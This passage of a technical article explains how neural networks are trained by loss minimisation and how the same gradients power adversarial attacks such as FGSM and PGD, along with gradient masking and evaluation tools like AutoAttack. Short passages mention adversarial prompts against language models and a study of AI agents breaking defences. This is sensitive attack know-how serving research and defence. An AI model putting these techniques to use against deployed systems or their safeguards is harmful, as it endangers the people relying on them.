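# Empirical risk minimisation and neural network training as the basis for attacks and defences in machine learning

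## How a neural network is trained by minimising its average loss

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. The function it computes depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and even a small image classifier can have more than a million of them. Training is the search for good values for these weights. Usually, the trainer gathers examples whose right answers are known, measures how badly the network does on average, and changes the weights in small steps until that average is low. Statisticians call this principle empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it underlies almost all learning from labelled examples, whether the task is filtering spam, reading road signs or detecting malware.

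Many of the best-studied attacks on machine learning use the same procedure for a different purpose. A trainer uses the loss to work out how to change the weights to reduce the network's errors, and an attacker can use it in the same way to change an image so that the errors increase. Anyone who can add examples to the training set has some influence over which weights minimise the average loss, and an unusually low loss on one example can reveal that it was in the training set. Defences change the loss being averaged, the examples, or the way the weights are updated.

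### Loss, risk and the training objective

A training pair (x, y) consists of an input x and its label y. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, x is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, represented by 3,072 numbers, and y is one of ten classes, such as frog or truck. The collection has 50,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing. The model is the function f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its parameters. A loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y) is a non-negative number that is large when the model's output fits the label badly.

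Suppose that examples come from some fixed probability distribution D over pairs. The risk of the model is its expected loss on a fresh example from D:

R(θ) = E[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ]

Nobody can compute R, because nobody knows D. The trainer has n training pairs and averages over those instead, which gives the empirical risk:

Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

ERM means choosing a θ that minimises Rₙ. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) treat all supervised learning as a form of ERM in which the loss depends on the algorithm, in *SoK*, their survey of security and privacy in machine learning.

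*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the formula does not specify which family of functions to search, or which member to select when several reach the same minimum. For a neural network, choosing the family means choosing the architecture. In deep learning, the optimisation algorithm determines which member is selected, usually without anyone having decided how it should.

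### Why cross-entropy stands in for the error count

The obvious loss for a classifier is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. It is nearly useless for training because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no prediction, so the derivative of the error rate is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to move the weights. The minimum can also be hard to compute by any method, according to a 1995 result of Höffgen and colleagues cited in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016). Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is high where the classifier makes errors.

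The most common surrogate is cross-entropy. The network produces scores s₁, …, sₖ for the k classes, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes the expression depends only on the margin m, the lead of the correct class's score over the best other score, and becomes

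ℓ = log(1 + exp(−m)).

The cross-entropy loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.693 at a margin of 0, and 3.049 at a margin of −3, which is a confident error. The lecture slides of Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, list two alternatives, the squared error and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), and later treat cross-entropy as an upper bound on the error count. That bound needs logarithms to base 2, because with natural logarithms an input with a margin just below 0 has a loss of about 0.693 but adds 1 to the error count.

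A surrogate loss can rank two classifiers differently from the error count. On ten examples, a classifier with a margin of 4 on nine and −8 on the tenth makes one error and has an average cross-entropy of 0.816. Another classifier, with a margin of 0.2 on five and −0.2 on the other five, makes five errors but has a lower average of 0.698. Minimising cross-entropy would favour the second classifier, which is wrong half the time, because a single badly misfit example can dominate the average.

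Why trust the substitution, then? For convex surrogates in the two-class case there is a simple test. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) restates the known result that such a loss points to the right prediction at every input exactly when it has a derivative at margin zero and that derivative is negative. The logistic loss passes, with slope −1/2. That is a statement about perfect minimisation over unrestricted functions, though, and a trainer never gets there. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved a bound for imperfect minimisers. Write "excess" for the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the best in its family. Then

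excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy).

The inequality holds in this form when the family contains the best possible predictor. The bound is fairly weak. An excess cross-entropy of 0.02 guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best, and guaranteeing that it is within one point requires an excess of 0.00005. If the family does not contain the best predictor, the bound includes additional constant terms, and *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) states that reducing the surrogate's excess to zero does not in general reduce the excess error to zero.

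### How the weights move

Cross-entropy is smooth, so it has a useful gradient, which is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size η and subtracts the result from the weights.

The smallest instructive case is logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. Labels are +1 or −1, the score is w·x (the sum of each weight times its input), and the margin is m = y(w·x). The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to w as

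−y x / (1 + exp(m)).

Suppose the weights start at (0, 0), the single training pair is x = (2, 1) with label +1, and the step size is 0.1. The score is 0, so the model gives each class probability one half, and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. The factor 1/(1 + exp(0)) is one half, so the gradient is (−1, −0.5). Subtracting a tenth of it moves the weights to (0.1, 0.05). The score on the same input is now 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, and the loss has fallen to log(1 + exp(−0.25)) = 0.576. A second step brings the weights to about (0.188, 0.094) and the loss to 0.486. The steps get shorter as the margin m grows, because the factor 1/(1 + exp(m)) shrinks. At a margin of 10 the factor is 0.000045, but it never reaches zero, so a larger margin always reduces the cross-entropy a little further.

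A network with hidden layers needs a way to get the derivative for weights that sit far from the output, and backpropagation supplies it. The method computes the output first, keeping the intermediate values, and then works backwards through the layers, multiplying by one local derivative at a time. Take a chain with one hidden unit, h = max(0, v·x), and a score s = w·h, with x = 2, v = 0.5, w = 1 and label +1. Going forward, h = 1, s = 1 and the loss is 0.313. Going backward:

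- the derivative of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + exp(1)) = −0.269
- for w, multiply by h, which gives −0.269
- for h, multiply by w instead, which again gives −0.269
- for v, multiply that last value by x, which gives −0.538

One step of size 0.1 changes w to 1.027 and v to 0.554, and the loss drops to 0.278. The backward pass takes the same order of computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are, which is why training a network with millions of them is practical. Applying the chain rule once more in the same pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the input x, which is the starting point for attacks on inputs.

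Computing the gradient over all n pairs for every step would be wasteful. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch B of K pairs and uses only those:

θ ← θ − (η/K) × (sum of the gradients of the loss over the pairs in B)

On CIFAR-10, a batch size of 100 gives 500 updates per pass through the data, whereas full gradient descent makes one. If the trainer picks batches uniformly at random, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so the average step follows the direction of full gradient descent, though any single step may raise Rₙ. For logistic regression, Rₙ is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. This is not guaranteed in general for networks with hidden layers, but in practice large ones usually reach a very low training loss.

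### The decision boundary and the distance to it

A trained classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, where two classes tie for the highest score. For a two-class linear model with weights w and offset b, the boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. After the first step of the worked example, the boundary is the line 0.1x₁ + 0.05x₂ = 0.

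How far must an input move to reach the boundary? The answer depends on how one measures the move. Let ‖δ‖ be the length of a change δ in some norm. Common choices are the Euclidean norm; the infinity-norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate; and the 1-norm, which is the sum of all the absolute changes. Each norm has a dual norm, defined as

‖w‖′ = the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

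Write s = w·x + b for the score at x. A change δ reaches the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −s. The definition of the dual norm implies |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖′ ‖δ‖, so any δ that reaches the boundary has length at least |s| / ‖w‖′. That length is also enough: take the u of length 1 at which w·u attains ‖w‖′ and move by −(s/‖w‖′)u. Hence

distance to the boundary = |s| / ‖w‖′.

*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) credits the use of the dual norm for such distances to Mangasarian (1999). The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are dual to each other. For the weights (0.1, 0.05) and the input (2, 1), whose score is 0.25, the three distances are:

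| Measure of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | A shortest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.112 | 2.24 | to (0, 0) |
| Infinity-norm | 0.15 | 1.67 | to (0.33, −0.67) |
| 1-norm | 0.1 | 2.5 | to (−0.5, 1) |

Under the infinity-norm, every coordinate can change at once, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The effect is modest with two inputs but can be very large with thousands of pixels.

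Margin and distance are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "margin" for both. *Linear Classification of data with Support Vector Machines* (2016) distinguishes a "functional" margin, the score times the label, from a "geometric" one, the Euclidean distance, whereas *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses "margin" only for the smallest distance from any training input to the boundary. Here the word always means the lead in score. The second training step above shows that the loss can fall without any increase in distance. It raised the margin from 0.25 to 0.47 and cut the loss by 0.09, but both weights grew in the same proportion, so the boundary did not move.

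A linear model with more than two classes gives each class i a score sᵢ using weights wᵢ. If the model assigns an input to class i, the distance from that input to a tie with class j is (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖′, and the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these over all j ≠ i. A deep network's boundary is generally not flat, and no such closed formula gives the distance to it.

### When a low training loss carries over to new data

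If we fix a model before drawing examples from D, its average loss on those examples approaches its risk as their number grows, by the law of large numbers. This is why a test set can be used to estimate risk. A model that errs on 5% of 10,000 fresh test images has a true error rate within about 0.4 percentage points of that, with 95% confidence. The average loss on the training set is a less reliable estimate, because the weights were chosen to make it small. A lookup table that stores every training pair and guesses on all other inputs has an empirical risk of zero, though it has learned nothing that helps with new inputs.

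Classical theory closes the gap with a stronger condition, uniform convergence: with high probability, the empirical risk and the true risk differ by at most ε for every function in the family at once. Let θ̂ be the empirical minimiser and θ* the best choice in the family. Then

R(θ̂) ≤ Rₙ(θ̂) + ε ≤ Rₙ(θ*) + ε ≤ R(θ*) + 2ε,

so the trained model is nearly as good as the best available. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the condition holds exactly when the family has finite capacity, capacity being a measure of how flexibly the family can fit arbitrary labels, and that the guarantee is stronger the smaller the capacity.

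All of this assumes that the training pairs and the later inputs are independent draws from the same D. In ordinary use the assumption is a convenient approximation, but an adversary has good reason to break it. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to a change in the distribution, either in training or after deployment. They also note that because risk is an average, it is almost unaffected by errors on rare inputs. If some region of input space has probability one in 10,000, a model can be wrong everywhere in it and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A user who meets inputs at random will hardly notice these errors, but an attacker can send only inputs from that region.

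### Many sets of weights fit the same data

A simple experiment exposed a second difficulty in applying the classical guarantee to neural networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in the CIFAR-10 training set with random ones and trained standard networks on them, changing nothing else. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1.65 million weights, still learned the random label of every training image. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the level of guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 85.75% on the test set. Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels without any retuning.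 Another network, AlexNet, however, did not converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The same paper shows by construction that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at n different points, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the points. The lowest point activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The first output weight can therefore set the first label, the second can correct the second label without changing the first, and each later weight can do the same for the next label. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, 102,352 weights suffice.

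The family of functions is therefore flexible enough to fit noise, so no uniform bound over the whole family can be small at this sample size. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that we cannot rescue the bound by assuming that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the family, because the same algorithm also reached weights that fit random labels. The theorems remain true, but their conditions fail, and the good test accuracy on real labels needs some other explanation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks fitting noise do more than memorise, since the main directions of variation in their weights line up with those of the input data.

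When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily as the fraction grew. This matters for security because a trainer who looks only at the final training error cannot tell that some of the labels are wrong.

This flexibility also means that the training data do not determine which solution training reaches. Suppose a linear model has only one training pair, x = (2, 1) with target value 1, and the loss is the squared error. The weights (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) all fit it exactly, but on the new input (0, 1) they predict 0.2, 0, 1 and −1. SGD started at zero can only add multiples of the training input to the weights, so it ends at (0.4, 0.2), which is also the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Zhang and colleagues show that the same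 holds for linear models in general. They caution that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Two networks that make no errors on the training data may therefore have quite different decision boundaries, depending on the architecture, the starting point and the optimiser.

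### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can exploit ERM in three main ways. At test time, when the weights are fixed, the attacker can change the input x. During training, the attacker can add or alter training pairs, which changes Rₙ and therefore the weights that minimise it. The attacker can also study the model's outputs or gradients without changing anything, either to prepare one of the other attacks or to learn about the training data. The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists these capabilities as control of the testing data, control of the training data and query access. It also includes control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and a "label limit", under which the attacker can alter training inputs but cannot choose their labels.

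Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters and, in NIST's definition, its training data. Such an attacker can compute exact gradients by backpropagation. Papernot and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include attackers who have only some of this information. NIST calls the intermediate cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, "gray-box". White-box access can be realistic, because companies ship compressed models inside phone software, where a determined person may be able to extract them.

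In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include scores or probabilities, the attack is score-based. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes, though doing this one coordinate at a time would take 3,073 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. If the output is only the predicted label, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker has to locate the decision boundary by finding inputs where the label changes. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so keeping the weights secret is weak protection on its own. Researchers who test a defence usually give the attacker white-box access to measure the worst case. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also covers adaptive attacks,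 in which the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

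## How the training loss is used to attack an input

In the earlier example of a chain with one hidden unit, multiplying the derivative for the hidden value, −0.269, by the weight v gives −0.134, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass therefore yields gradients for both the weights and the input, and the input gradient adds very little computation. An attacker raises the loss by adding a multiple of the input gradient to the input, whereas a trainer subtracts a multiple of the weight gradient from the weights.

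For logistic regression the two gradients differ only in that x and w change places:

| | Training | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the pair (x, y) | the weights w and the label y |
| Gradient of the loss | −y x / (1 + exp(m)) | −y w / (1 + exp(m)) |
| Value at w = (0.1, 0.05), x = (2, 1), y = +1 | (−0.876, −0.438) | (−0.044, −0.022) |
| Direction of the move | against the gradient | along the gradient |

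Researchers limit an attacker to a perturbation set, the changed versions of an input that the attacker may use. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, which would show nothing about the classifier. An adversarial example is an input changed within this set to make the model err. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the right set depends on the problem and can include small rotations or shifts of an image. The most common choice is a limit ε on the size of the change in some norm. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the infinity-norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack within the set, and clean accuracy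 is the share it classifies correctly without an attack.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Write g for the input gradient. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d.

Under an infinity-norm limit, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The choice that raises the sum most is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so

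δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass. Under a Euclidean limit the same reasoning gives δ = ε g/‖g‖, a step of length ε along the gradient itself.

For logistic regression, FGSM maximises the loss exactly, because the margin is a linear function of the input and the loss rises whenever the margin falls. In the two-input example, both components of the loss gradient are negative, so with ε = 1.7 the attack moves (2, 1) to (0.3, −0.7). This point is just across the boundary, with a score of −0.005, which agrees with the infinity-norm distance to the boundary of 1.67 calculated earlier.

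For example, a linear two-class model for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs, and its weights might all be either +0.01 or −0.01. If ε is 8/255, about 0.031, changing a single colour value by ε moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all 3,072 changes lower the margin, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.017. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.9, which means the model gives the correct class a probability of 71%. The attack lowers the margin to −0.06, so the model misclassifies the image. For random noise of the same size to cause this error, its effect on the margin would have to be about 52 standard deviations from the mean.

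### Many small steps

A deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step based on the gradient at the starting point can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. (The name comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.) For an infinity-norm limit it works like this:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point of the perturbation set.
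2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every coordinate by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the set: wherever a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit. Keep pixel values within their valid range as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a colour value is 100 on a 0 to 255 scale, ε is 8, α is 2 and the random start puts the value at 105. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign. With a Euclidean limit, the step follows the gradient's own direction, and if the total change is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε.

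With very small steps, PGD may never reach the edge of the set, and with very large ones the input jumps from one limit to the other. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used steps of 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. Seven such steps can move a value from its original level to either limit, but not from one limit to the other. The loss inside the set has many local maxima and a single run finds only one of them, so a thorough attacker restarts PGD from several random points and keeps the best result.

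To see how far the maximum PGD finds might fall short of the best one, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out a rare, much higher maximum that gradient steps seldom reach.

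The number of steps and restarts nonetheless affects the result. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked inputs had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean inputs, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. PGD also searches for a high loss, which usually but not always means an error.

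The same principle applies to text. An attacker can search for wording that raises or lowers a language model's loss, although text consists of separate symbols and cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats both prompts that draw objectionable content from language models and changes to images as parts of the same subject.

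### The first experiments

The earliest attack on deep networks was slower than FGSM and aimed at a particular wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an input x that would make a network assign a chosen label to x + r. They could not solve that problem directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the chosen label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

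On MNIST, this reduced the accuracy of all six models on the training set to 0%. The average root-mean-square change needed, over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.062 for a linear classifier. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the network with hidden layers. Its accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable. On ImageNet, an average change of 0.0065, too small to see, was enough to make AlexNet misclassify images, and it labelled every altered picture in the published figure an ostrich.

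Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that are close to nearly every input, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still fail under attack. They described this as a possible explanation and did not measure how common the pockets were.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues obtained similarly high error rates with a single step. Their main networks used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. They also attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, a generative model that learned the distribution of digits as well as their labels, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point.

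| Model | Data and ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Generative model | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

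An ε of 0.25 is large, about eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 today. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits.

### Is linearity to blame?

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea of pockets and argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from the arithmetic of the worked example. An attacker can move a linear model's score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. This total grows with n, even though the limit on each input stays at ε. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, and the results for linear models support it. A logistic regression model that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

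Extending the argument to deep networks requires assuming that they too are nearly linear over the perturbation set. One good reason to expect this is that designers favour units such as max(0, ·), which is linear on either side of zero, because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's ten scores as they moved an image further along the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples occupied only tiny pockets of input space.

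The assumption of linearity is less reliable for larger changes. FGSM and PGD would do equally well against an exactly linear network, but twenty steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 10 percentage points more than FGSM did. That network had been trained on attacked inputs, so it may be less linear than most. But Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. When ε was small, they found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to produce similar examples.

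The attack also succeeds only if the achievable change in the score exceeds the margin, a condition Goodfellow and colleagues leave largely implicit. The score w·x is itself a sum of n terms, so it could also grow with n. If the image in the worked example had a margin of 9 instead of 0.9, the attack would reduce it to 8.04 and fail. Linearity does not explain why trained networks have margins that are small compared with their weights.

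The other model families give mixed evidence. An ensemble of twelve networks still erred on 91.1% of attacked inputs, although averaging should have removed most adversarial examples if they were quirks of individual networks. Learning the distribution of the digits did not seem to help either, though only one generative model was tested. Goodfellow and colleagues count the RBF network as support for their view, because it is strongly nonlinear and had very low confidence when it was wrong. But it was still wrong more than half the time, and many attackers only need the model to be wrong. FGSM also relies on a linear approximation, so it is probably weakest against this kind of model, and a stronger attack might have found more errors. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper RBF networks that both resisted attack and fitted the training set well.

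On balance, near-linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples when margins are modest, and it explains well why FGSM succeeds. The evidence does not show that linearity is the only cause, or that making a network less linear would protect it.

### When the gradient is hidden

A defence can defeat FGSM and PGD without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose the defender in the worked example multiplies every weight by 1,000. The sign of the score is unchanged for every image, so the classifier makes the same decisions, and moving each colour value by 8/255 still causes an error. But the margin of 0.9 is now 900, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(900)) in the input gradient is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM returns the original image. Someone who tested the classifier only with FGSM or PGD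 would report a robust accuracy equal to its clean accuracy.

This effect, called gradient masking, misled researchers early on. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), existing attacks failed against defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, but new attacks showed that the defence offered only limited protection.

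Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers, without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that the defence itself had made useless, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence had set for the attacker. Three of the seven illustrate what went wrong, all at ε = 0.031:

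| Defence | Why PGD failed | How the new attack worked | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | the encoding jumps between fixed levels and has no useful derivative | a smooth stand-in for the encoding, on the backward pass only | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | the gradient differs with every random draw | an average over many draws | 32.8% | 0% |
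| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | the gradient vanishes over a long chain of computations | a smooth stand-in, as for thermometer encoding | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding also tests the linearity argument, because its designers meant it to break the linear response of networks. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps between levels stopped PGD from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them, and without adversarial training the encoded network had 0% accuracy under the new attack, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, its accuracy was still below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

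Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, below what the designers had claimed.

Five warning signs can alert a researcher to masking, according to Athalye and colleagues:

- a single step works better than many steps
- a black-box attack works better than a white-box one
- an attack with no size limit falls short of 100% success
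- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger ε does not increase the success rate

The first two signs are suspicious because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that some defences based on random noise can pass all five tests and still depend on masking.

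### AutoAttack and tests built for one defence

Much of the trouble came from letting each team choose the attack used to test its own defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. It fixes two problems with PGD. Its version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

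The other repair replaces cross-entropy with a loss that multiplying the scores cannot hide. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

−(correct score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the first class correct, it equals −1/2. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −1/2, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would disappear. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

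- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD on a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses up to 5,000 queries

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. For example, one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

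Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD had estimated that network's robustness fairly accurately. Square Attack, which is black-box, was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a warning sign of gradient masking, so gradient attacks alone probably overstate robustness on MNIST, even for well-regarded defences.

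Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It cannot replace an adaptive attack designed for that defence. They had to change the procedure for classifiers with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. The accuracy of one such defence under attack fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy figure for each of its models. It had more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked set of four attacks with an automatic search for good combinations.

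More recent findings suggest that the problem persists. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reviews several of them second-hand. Li and colleagues (2025) found that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and the balance between its clean and adversarial losses. This is more worrying than the failure of another novel defence, because adversarial training had been the main survivor of the 2018 tests. Kassis and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to add noise to an image and then remove it before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. PixelDefend had failed in much the same way seven years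 earlier. *AUTO-ART* also describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, so automating them is an obvious idea. According to Talluri, Carlini and colleagues (2025) asked language-model agents to break published defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but on only 13% of the defences in their original code. A stronger model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the original defences. Those models date from 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can break.

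## Why training leaves the decision boundary close to the data

A small change to an input can cause an error only if the decision boundary passes close to that input. ERM does not directly keep the boundary away from the training inputs, because the average loss depends only on the classifier's outputs at those inputs. Two networks can fit the training data equally well even if one has a boundary halfway between the classes and the other has a boundary that almost touches every training input.

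### How close the boundary is

Robust accuracy also measures distance, because a correctly classified input withstands every attack of size up to ε only if it lies more than ε from the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images misclassified 12.7% of the clean test images. Twenty steps of PGD caused it to misclassify another 41.5%, so at least that share of the images were correctly classified but within 8/255 of the boundary in the infinity-norm. An ordinary network has a robust accuracy of about 0% at this limit, so its boundary lies within 8/255 of practically every test image.

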